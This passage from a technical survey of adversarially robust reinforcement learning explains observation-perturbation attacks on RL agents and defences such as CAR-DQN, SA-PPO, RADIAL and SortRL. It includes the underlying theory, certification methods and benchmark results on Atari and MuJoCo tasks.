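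The difficulty comes from observation attacks. If the attacker may alter the true state, the action or the reward but not the observation, and the agent sees its state, an optimal defence against an attacker who wants to minimise the agent's return can also be computed in polynomial time. The coin toss worked in the ring because an attacker who alters observations has to commit before the agent draws its action. An attacker who alters actions sees the chosen action first, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

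Sometimes an agent can defend against the attacker without giving up any value. In McMahan and colleagues' ten-by-ten grid, an agent crosses from one corner to the other past lava, and the attacker can operate only in two unmonitored areas. By falsifying position reports there, the attacker can steer an agent following an ordinary optimal policy into the lava, which cuts the policy's value from 3 to −100. The computed defence takes a path between the two areas and still earns 3. This defence requires a path along which the reports are reliable.

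### Attacks that never change the best action

Li and colleagues start from the observation that when an attacker adds faint noise to a video game screen, the network may choose a different action even though the right action is still the same. The noise doesn't change the actual state of the game, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

To make this precise, they define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state, which contains only those members of the perturbation set that share its best action under the ordinary optimal values $Q^*$:

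$$B^*(s) = \Big\{ \hat{s} \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \Big\}.$$

The 2024 paper assumes that $B^*(s) = B(s)$ in every state. An extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead restricts the attacker to $B^*(s)$ and calls the resulting model an intrinsic SA-MDP. The change is mostly in presentation.

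Under either version, the ordinary optimal policy takes the same action at every observation the attacker can show for a given state, so its return is the same with or without an attack. No policy can get a higher return under attack, because it is still choosing actions in the same environment, where the ordinary optimal policy already gets the highest possible return. The main result is therefore that the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. It is deterministic and loses no return when there is no attacker.

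In the ring, the best action is to move in $S_1$ and to stay in the other states. The intrinsic neighbourhood of $S_1$ therefore contains only $S_1$, and those of $S_2$ and $S_3$ contain only $S_2$ and $S_3$. Under the assumption, the attacker can make the agent confuse $S_2$ with $S_3$, which is harmless because the best action is the same in both. It can no longer make the agent confuse $S_1$ with either of them, which is the attack that produced the counterexample, so the counterexample no longer applies.

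Li and colleagues reach the result by a longer route that leads to their algorithm. They define a "consistent adversarial robust" (CAR) operator, a version of the Bellman target in which the attacker chooses the next observation:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{car}} Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s')} Q\Big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat{s},a')\Big).$$

Inside the minimum, the agent picks the action that looks best at the false observation $\hat{s}$, and the formula evaluates that action at the true state $s'$. If an optimal robust policy exists, its values are a fixed point of this operator, meaning that the operator leaves them unchanged. In the intrinsic model, $Q^*$ is a fixed point because the action that looks best at $\hat{s}$ is also the best at $s'$. The minimum then makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

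Unlike the operator for a fixed policy, this one is not a contraction. Suppose one action is worth 20 and the other 10 in the true state, but the two are almost tied at some nearby observation. A tiny change in the estimates can reverse the near-tie, letting the attacker show that observation and make the agent take the worse action, which lowers the result by $10\gamma$. Small errors can therefore grow, and repeated application need not converge to $Q^*$. For environments where rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, Li and colleagues prove that repeated application gets within $2\gamma\epsilon L/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, where $L$ measures how fast they vary. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $198\,\epsilon L$, so the guarantee is useful only for very small budgets.

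### How rare the exceptions are

The assumption fails in any state that has a neighbour with a different best action. Li and colleagues argue that these states are rare. On any path from a state where braking is best to one where accelerating is best, the values of the two actions must either be equal at some point or jump. Every exceptional state therefore lies within $\epsilon$ of a tie or a jump. Li and colleagues estimate that such states fill a share of the state space of order $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

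That estimate is too favourable. Its proof in the 2025 paper requires that ties occur at only finitely many states. But a tie between two actions is a single equation, whose solutions in a $d$-dimensional space normally form a surface. The states within $\epsilon$ of a surface fill a share of the space proportional to $\epsilon$, whatever the dimension. In an 11-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and $\epsilon = 0.075$, the states within $\epsilon$ of a single point fill less than a billionth of the volume, while those within $\epsilon$ of a flat boundary across the middle fill 15%.

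A better argument for the same conclusion bounds how much value a mistake loses. Suppose that no action's optimal value changes by more than $L\epsilon$ when the state shifts by $\epsilon$. Then the action that looks best at the false observation is worse than the best action by at most $2L\epsilon$, because each of the two values being compared is off by at most $L\epsilon$. Over a whole run, the loss is at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So the ordinary optimal policy may well choose the wrong action near a smooth boundary, but it loses little value by doing so.

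This bound is not useful when values jump, as at the edge of a cliff, or when the budget is so large that $L\epsilon$ is a serious loss. In the earlier driving example, a one-metre error changes the value of moving right by 30, so the bound is useless.

### Why the average error is the wrong thing to reduce

Ordinary training produces such fragile agents, which is puzzling if the ordinary optimal policy is robust. DQN is trained to find that policy, yet faint noise can make it lose every point at Pong.

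Li and colleagues' explanation is that DQN reduces the average error of its value estimates, while an attacker exploits the largest errors. Suppose the states are positions between 0 and 1, and a network ranks the actions correctly except in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide. The network is wrong at 0.005% of positions, so without an attacker its mistakes would almost never matter. But every position is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so an attacker who can shift the observed position by up to 0.01 can always trigger a mistake.

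They prove more generally that there is an MDP in which, however small the average error, some value function with that error leads the agent to act well at nearly every true state but lets it be fooled at every true state. This also holds for the mean square error and the mean of any higher power of the error. If instead the largest error anywhere is at most $\delta$, the agent can choose wrongly only where its two best actions are worth nearly the same. In their one-dimensional example, the attackable states then shrink to a strip about $2\epsilon$ wide around the boundary.

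Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so an algorithm has to work with the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and its own Bellman target. For the largest error, the link between the two is simple:

$$\max_{s,a} |Q - Q^*| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{s,a} |\mathcal{T}Q - Q|,$$

where $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the ordinary Bellman target. No such link holds in general from the average Bellman error to the largest value error. The 2025 paper extends the argument to policy-gradient methods by measuring how far a policy's probabilities are from those of an improved policy, and again finds that a small average gap allows complete vulnerability.

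These theorems show that a network with a small average error can be fragile. The collapse of undefended Atari agents suggests that training often produces such networks, though the theorems do not show this.

### CAR-DQN

The algorithm built on this argument, CAR-DQN, cannot compute the largest error over all states, so it approximates it. For each stored step $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$, it searches the perturbation set for the observation with the largest error,

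$$\ell_i = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s'_i, a') - Q(\hat{s}, a_i) \Big|,$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network. It then minimises a weighted sum of these errors over a batch, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. A small $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step in the batch, and a very large one gives a plain average.

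In this formula, the Bellman error at $\hat{s}$ should compare $Q(\hat{s},a_i)$ with a target for $\hat{s}$, but the agent never acted from $\hat{s}$, so the algorithm uses the true state's target instead. In effect, this trains the network to give every observation in the perturbation set the same value. This consistency objective on values is appropriate if all those observations are perturbed versions of one state. If some of them are real states with different values, the network learns incorrect values for them.

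Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN on four Atari games with a budget of 1/255, starting from a trained DQN. They compared it with SA-DQN (Zhang and colleagues' consistency method), RADIAL, and WocaR, which trains on an estimate of the worst-case value. The table gives average scores from the 2025 version of the paper, which added attacks with larger budgets than the agents had trained for. All the defended agents in the table handled the search over observations by computing bounds on the network's output.

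| Agent | RoadRunner, no attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | BankHeist, no attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,317 | 22 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,030 |
| RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,093 |
| WocaR | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,094 |
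| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,191 |

At the budget used in training, CAR-DQN scores highest in RoadRunner and about the same as the best other agent in the remaining games. Its scores with and without an attack are nearly identical, and they are no lower than the undefended agent's except in Freeway (33.2 against 33.9). This fits the claim that an agent can be robust without scoring lower when there is no attack. But RADIAL does much better in RoadRunner at budgets of 3/255 and 5/255. Its guarantee there is also stronger, since bounds on the network's output certify that the preferred action cannot change in 99.4% of frames for RADIAL, compared with 76.0% for CAR-DQN.

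The experiments on the loss function are more revealing than the comparison with other methods. They support a somewhat different explanation from the one Li and colleagues give. These are the RoadRunner scores:

| Error that training reduces | No attack | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, without searching nearby observations | 43,795 | 0 |
| Average of each step's largest nearby error | 40,890 | 36,760 |
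| Weighted towards the worst steps ($\lambda = 1$) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Only the worst step in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the robustness comes from searching the perturbation set during training, even when the loss averages over steps. Weighting the worst steps more heavily adds a useful amount, but using only the worst step halves the score because it wastes most of the data. In the other three games, an agent trained on the plain average of the errors found by this search loses at most about 2% of its score under attack. There is therefore strong evidence for controlling the largest error near each visited state, but weaker evidence for controlling the largest error over all states.

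### CAR-PPO

CAR-PPO applies the idea to policy-gradient training. It computes PPO's clipped objective at the nearby observation where that objective is lowest. If an action did well, this is the observation where the new policy is least likely to choose that action. CAR-PPO again gives more weight to steps with worse results, and it adds the resulting term to the ordinary PPO loss.

Li and colleagues tested it on four MuJoCo robots under six attacks, including Robust Sarsa, PA-AD and a learned attacker. Because results vary a lot between training runs, they trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median agent. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under the six attacks.

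| Robot (budget) | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,622 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

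The gains on Walker2d and HalfCheetah are very large, but they depend on $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues chose separately for each robot. On Walker2d, the lowest return is 4,303 with $\lambda = 100$, but 1,098 with $\lambda = 10$ and 1,362 with $\lambda = 1000$. The last two are close to WocaR's. Someone applying the method to a new task would need to search for the right $\lambda$, using strong attacks to test each value.

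### Where the assumption holds

An attack can change the best action only if it can make one real state look like another. With an attack budget of $\epsilon$, two states can produce the same observation only if they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. In an Atari game, moving a ball by one pixel normally changes some pixel values by far more than 2/255. Almost no two screens that call for different actions are close enough to confuse, so a noisy screen still identifies the true one. A network that read images perfectly could ignore the attack, which succeeds only because real networks misread some images. The assumption that one policy can be best in every state is therefore very nearly true in these games.

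As further evidence, Li and colleagues point to CAR-DQN's scores, which stay close with and without PGD attacks throughout training in all four games. This shows that a trained agent can keep its score under attack, but it is weaker evidence for the assumption, which is about the best actions in neighbouring states and not the behaviour of one network.

Position readings are different because a false one looks just like a true one. Being one metre from a wall is as ordinary for a car as being two metres from it, so better perception cannot help. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a close wall, a car that always moves right does far better under attack than the ordinary optimal policy, so the ordinary optimal policy is not the robust one. The same is true in grid worlds where the attacker can shift the reported position by a cell.

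An intrinsic SA-MDP can describe such a case only if the attacker cannot report a position that calls for a different action, yet those are the only reports useful to the attacker. The intrinsic model therefore does not cover attacks of this kind, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that it applies wherever the SA-MDP does.

The MuJoCo robots are an intermediate case. A slightly shifted list of joint angles and velocities is itself a possible state, so the agent cannot recover the true state from it. The theorems also assume a finite list of actions, whereas these robots choose torques from a continuous range. The best torque normally changes a little with every change of posture, so the assumption that nearby states share a best action, taken strictly, fails almost everywhere. If anything protects the agent, it is that a slightly wrong torque reduces the return only slightly. On HalfCheetah,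 CAR-PPO loses only 4% of its return under the worst attack tested, so false readings within that attack budget seem to hide little information that the robot needs. On Hopper it loses more than half. Either the attack there hides essential information, or a better policy exists and training has not found it. We cannot tell which from the scores, because the best achievable worst-case value is unknown.

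## Training the agent to keep its action unchanged

A consistency objective relies on the idea that an attacker should be able to lower the agent's return only a little if the agent's behaviour changes only a little between nearby observations. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound on the drop in return and used the bound to design penalties for three common algorithms.

### How much a small change can cost

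The bound measures change by the total-variation distance, which is half the summed difference between two sets of action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\big|.$$

If a car brakes with probability 0.9 at the true state and 0.7 at the false observation, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.2. A distance of 0 means identical behaviour, and a distance of 1 means the two have no action in common. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper compares a policy's ordinary value with its worst-case value:

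$$\max_s \big[ V^\pi(s) - \underline{V}_\pi(s) \big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1 in size, $\alpha$ is $2 \times 9{,}901 = 19{,}802$. An agent that earns 1 at every step collects a discounted total of 100, so the bound allows it to lose its whole return at a distance of about 0.005.

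The constant is slightly wrong because the original proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects it to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 20,000 here. This constant has a simple explanation. If the distance is at most $\delta$, the attack changes the agent's action with probability at most $\delta$ at each step. Discounting makes the run effectively 100 steps long, so the attack changes at most $100\delta$ actions on average. Each changed action can at worst turn a future worth 100 into one worth −100, a loss of 200, so the average total loss is at most $200 \times 100\delta = 20{,}000\,\delta$.

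In most tasks a single wrong action does far less damage than that, so the bound is very loose. But small changes in action probabilities can still greatly reduce the agent's value. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step for walking along a cliff edge, and one wrong step ends all reward. If an attacker raises the probability of that step from 0 to 0.005, the agent's value drops from 100 to about 67. At 0.05, it drops to 16.

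The theorem also bounds only the gap between the two values, and a policy that performs equally badly in both cases has no gap. It therefore supports penalising inconsistency while still maximising return, but at this scale it gives no useful guarantee about the result.

### The penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

Each method adds a penalty, weighted by $\kappa$, to the algorithm's ordinary training loss. The theorem uses a maximum over all states, which cannot be computed during training, so the penalties sum over the states in a batch of experience.

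For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution. A network outputs its mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The total-variation distance is awkward to compute here, but it is never more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, scaled by the noise. This gives the penalty

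$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big).$$

If a joint's torque has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a false observation can shift the mean torque by 0.1, the penalty at that state is 0.02. The distance may then be as high as 0.1, which is twenty times the level at which the theorem's bound no longer rules out a total loss.

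Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy that outputs one exact action. The total-variation distance between two exact actions is 1 if they differ at all, so it cannot tell a tiny change from a large one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the policy as if it added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its action. The distance is then roughly proportional to the gap between the two actions, and the penalty is

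$$\mathcal{R}_{DDPG} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(s) - \pi(\hat{s})\|_2,$$

where the $\pi$ under the square root is the number. (By the definition of distance above, the constant should be half as large, but $\kappa$ absorbs the difference.)

A DQN takes the action $a^*(s)$ with the highest value, so the attacker needs another action to overtake it:

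$$\mathcal{R}_{DQN} = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*(s))\big],\ -c \Big\}.$$

If braking has the highest value at the true state, but accelerating is ahead by 0.3 at some nearby observation, that state adds 0.3 to the penalty. Training reduces the penalty until braking leads by the small margin $c$ at every nearby observation, and a larger lead does not reduce it further. The penalty treats the agent's current choice at the true state as correct, so if that choice is a mistake, training on the penalty alone spreads the mistake to nearby observations.

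Zhang and colleagues call the resulting agents SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. In all three, the perturbation budget grows from zero to its full size during training.

### Finding the worst nearby observation

All three penalties require the worst observation in the perturbation set, which nobody can find exactly for a large network. For the PPO penalty, ordinary gradient search starting from the true state cannot move away from it, because the change in action is at its minimum of zero there and so the gradient is also zero.

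Langevin gradient steps get around this by adding random noise:

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\hat{s}_k + \eta \nabla \mathcal{R}(\hat{s}_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\; \xi\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, $\beta$ sets how weak the noise is, and "proj" moves the result back into the perturbation set. SA-PPO takes ten steps per state and SA-DDPG takes five. The search may miss the worst observation, in which case training reduces an underestimate of the penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that the published code implements the Langevin steps incorrectly and that all later codebases inherited the error. Scores for this variant may therefore not reflect what the formula would achieve.

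Another option is to train a second network to output the worst observation directly, as *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) does. This network can also miss the worst observation.

Convex relaxation avoids the search by computing an upper bound on the penalty. Interval bound propagation, the form that needs the least computation, calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take from the ranges in the layer before. If an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a unit that doubles it and subtracts 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These ranges are often much too wide because the calculation leaves out how units depend on each other. If two units each copy this input, their difference is always zero, but their ranges alone allow any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Tighter relaxations express each unit's limits as functions of the input, which preserves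 much of this dependence but takes more computation.

Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a tighter method. The true penalty cannot exceed the bound, so reducing the bound limits the penalty. Training an Atari agent on a single graphics card took them about 15 hours with a plain DQN, 40 with gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation.

### The 2020 experiments on robots

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO settings tuned in earlier work and searched only over the weight $\kappa$. They also tried naive adversarial training, which alters the observations with an attack during half or all of the training steps but leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Each cell in the table below gives the average return over 50 episodes without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest of five attacks.

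| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, attacked for half of training | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO, attacked throughout training | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO, Langevin steps | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

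SA-PPO's most impressive result was on Humanoid, where it lost only 8% of its return under the strongest attack and also outperformed PPO without an attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times and found the same advantage. Poor tuning of the baseline does not explain this advantage, because they had already retuned PPO on this robot, raising its return from about 2,000 to about 5,000.

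The gain on Hopper is much smaller, and testing with only a weak attack would have hidden this. One of the five attacks shows the agent the nearby observation that PPO's value network rates lowest. The Langevin agent scored 3,665 under this attack, more than it scored with no attack. This attack often does no harm because an observation of a bad situation doesn't necessarily lead to a bad action. Under the strongest attack, the same agent scored 1,403.

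With naive adversarial training, the agents barely learned to move on any of the three robots. With DDPG, a Hopper agent attacked for half of its training still earned a reward of 2,694 without an attack, but only 41 under the strongest attack.

SA-DDPG did better. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent 11 times on five tasks and reported the median run. With convex relaxation, the return under the strongest attack rose from 142 to 1,820 on Ant, and from 92 to the full score of 1,000 on a pendulum-balancing task.

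Convex relaxation also gives a certificate, which is a proven limit on how far any permitted attack can shift the action. On a scale where each action runs from −1 to 1, the average limit was 0.05 for Hopper and 0.79 for the pendulum. Under attack, the Hopper agent's return fell from 3,128 to 1,202, while the pendulum agent's return did not fall. The size of the change in action did not predict the loss well, probably because a pendulum controller can correct a bad push at the next step, whereas a hopping robot that loses its balance falls over.

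On Hopper, the penalty reduced the certified KL divergence as intended, from 32 for plain PPO to 0.12 for SA-PPO. But a divergence of 0.12 still allows a total-variation distance of about 0.25, which is fifty times too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

### Atari scores and certificates

In Atari games, a certificate can prove that no permitted attack changes the agent's preferred action in a given frame. The action certification rate is the share of frames with such a certificate. The next table gives the 2020 paper's scores without an attack and under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

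| Game | DQN, attacked for half of training | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation | Certified (convex relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

When SA-DQN was trained with convex relaxation, the attack had almost no effect in any of the four games. The training lowered the score without an attack mainly in Freeway, where SA-DQN scored 30 and an undefended DQN scored 34.

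The agents trained with gradient search had a certification rate of zero in every game, even in Pong, where PGD attacks did not lower their score. The bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about a network trained without them, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that an attack exists.

An agent's score under attack can be far higher than the score that can be proved. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested SA-DQN on RoadRunner with a pessimistic measure that makes the agent take, in every frame, the lowest-valued action the bounds cannot rule out. SA-DQN scored 0 on this measure and 44,300 under the PGD attack. Its true worst-case score could be anywhere between these figures.

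A certificate for every frame of an episode guarantees that episode's score, but only from the same starting conditions. The number of possible episodes grows exponentially with the number of frames that lack a certificate. With 20 such frames and two possible actions in each, there are more than a million sequences to check. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that certifying the return was infeasible for most tasks.

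Later work certifies the expected return instead, by adding random noise to the agent's observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains Q-learning agents to increase the budget at which the expected return provably stays above a chosen threshold. The designer still has to choose between a high guaranteed return and a large budget.

### Counting the cost of a changed action

SA-DQN's penalty treats all changes of action alike, so swapping two equally good actions counts as much as driving into a wall. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced, takes the cost into account. For DQN, it uses interval bounds to find the lowest value $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ that the chosen action $a$ could appear to have, and the highest value $\overline{Q}(s,y)$ that each other action $y$ could appear to have. It then minimises

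$$\sum_y D_y \cdot \max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_y \big), \qquad D_y = \max\big(0,\ Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen action is worth 10 but could appear to be worth as little as 8. One alternative is worth 9.8 and could appear to be worth 11, so an attacker may be able to make the agent take it. The agent would lose only 0.2 in value, so this alternative adds 0.62 to the training loss. A second alternative is worth 4 and could appear to be worth 7. No attack can make the agent prefer it, but it adds 12 to the training loss because taking it would lose 6 in value and the gap between 7 and 8 is narrow. Training therefore concentrates on widening that gap.

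RADIAL makes PPO's clipped objective pessimistic by using the lowest probability the bounds allow for an action with a positive advantage, and the highest for one with a negative advantage. CAR-PPO targets a similar worst case but searches for an observation that produces it instead of using bounds.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL on an Atari game in 17 hours, including the standard training it starts from, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. They also tested it on ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. In FruitBot, a PGD attack of 5/255 reduced a PPO agent's score on levels it had not trained on from 26.1 to 8.5, but reduced RADIAL's only from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper without an attack, RADIAL scored 6.6 on the training levels compared with PPO's 8.7, but 3.9 compared with 4.2 on new levels, so some of the skill lost to consistency training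 did not carry over to new levels anyway.

### Building consistency into the network

Instead of penalising changes in the output, a designer can build a network whose output cannot change quickly. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, do this with SortRL. Its network gives each action a score $g_a(s)$ and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no score can change by more than the largest change to any single pixel:

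$$\max_a |g_a(s_1) - g_a(s_2)| \le \|s_1 - s_2\|_\infty.$$

An attack with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore change any action's score by at most $\epsilon$. If the best action leads by at least $2\epsilon$, the attack cannot put another action ahead of it. We can check this from the scores, without search or relaxation.

The guarantee comes from how each unit works. A unit adds constants to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum with weight $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$ on the $i$-th largest. For any two input vectors, the first three operations never increase the largest difference between corresponding entries. The weighted sum doesn't increase it either, because the weights are positive and add up to no more than 1.

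These networks are hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning because they need a correction for each layer's average output, which keeps shifting as the agent's experience changes. Nie and colleagues therefore train a normal agent first, record 100,000 Atari states with the actions it chose, and train the new network to score those actions well above the alternatives. The next table gives scores under PGD at 5/255, five times the perturbation size used to train SA-DQN and RADIAL, and then the share of actions certified at 1/255.

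| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.8 / 100% | 21 / 89.5% | 21 / 100% |
| Freeway | 27.7 / 100% | 29.1 / 99.8% | 33.9 / 99.9% |
| BankHeist | 1,130 / 97.6% | 1,183 / 98.2% | 1,318 / 99.7% |
| RoadRunner | 3,350 / 60.2% | 23,820 / 99.4% | 40,905 / 99.98% |

SortRL does best or ties for best in every game. This may be partly because it is trained for a wide lead, while the other two are trained for safety at 1/255. The Pong results also show that a certificate at one budget implies little about larger budgets. SA-DQN has a perfect certification rate at 1/255 but loses almost every point at 5/255, whereas RADIAL has a lower certification rate and loses none.

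Nie and colleagues argue that penalties restrict what a network can express and so lower its return when there is no attack. Their own method, SortRL, also scored slightly below its teacher in this setting on two simple control tasks, and they suggest the same explanation. SortRL also needs a finite list of actions.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) describes the same trade-off in robot control. Researchers first tried to limit how fast the policy changes everywhere, but this made the policy too rigid, so they limited it only near each visited state. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the usual implementation of this local limit smooths too little, and corrected it. Their four-legged robot walked smoothly and coped with sudden changes in its target speed. This result is useful, but such changes are a much milder test than an attacker.

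### When nearby observations need different actions

A consistency penalty pushes the agent towards taking the same action in two nearby states, even when the best actions differ. As the earlier driving example showed, this can lower the return when readings are accurate and raise it when an attacker swaps them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, so the weight $\kappa$ has to reflect that likelihood.

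SortRL's certificates support the argument of Li and colleagues that such states are rare, at least for faint noise on a game screen. Two states certified at radius $\epsilon$ for different actions must be at least $2\epsilon$ apart. SortRL certifies nearly every frame at $\epsilon = 1/255$ and still scores high, which is possible only if frames less than $2/255$ apart almost never require different actions.

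Other researchers change which observations count as neighbours. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) compares states that the agent could have reached from the same previous state, instead of all states within a fixed distance. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises only changes of action from one step to the next. In most of its tests, the resulting policies were about as insensitive to random observation noise as those trained with several explicit penalties on nearby observations. The paper suggests that consistency training lowers return because it restricts the policy in many directions, including those in which the state seldom moves.

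This is a promising way to reduce the drawback when the sensor is noisy, but less so against an attacker, who can choose directions that the environment never produces and that training therefore left unconstrained.

A policy can also keep the penalty low by acting equally badly on true and false states. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), which trains drones to keep apart when someone falsifies their GPS positions, adds a second penalty to prevent this. The first KL term keeps the policy's behaviour similar on true and false positions, and the second keeps it close to an already trained policy when the positions are true.

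### When an attack gets through

Consistency training is meant to stop attacks from changing the agent's action, but it does not prepare the agent for attacks that succeed. It gives the agent no reason to keep away from the cliff edge, where one changed action is fatal. In the driving simulator described earlier, attacks rarely changed RADIAL's action, yet RADIAL had the lowest score.

One answer is to make successful attacks impossible, as the certificates do in Pong. Where this can't be done, the penalties need to account for the consequences of a mistake. RADIAL does so for one action at a time, and WocaR gives the penalty more weight in states where a mistake could be disastrous. In their paper on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues class both SA-PPO's penalty and RADIAL as single-state objectives that do not account for how damage builds up over a run.

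In their paper on the unified view, Andam and colleagues prove a bound that explains why it helps to combine the two. With $\pi^{wc}$ for the policy's behaviour under the worst attack and $J$ for expected return,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{wc}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi, \pi^{wc})\big],$$

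where $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action and the averages run over the states the policy visits without an attack. The first term is the average cost of the actions the attack provokes, which RADIAL reduces. The second is the consistency penalty, and its constant is now small in tasks where no single action matters much.

They then tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, far more than earlier studies used. The table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under the three types of attack.

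| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with the SA-PPO penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
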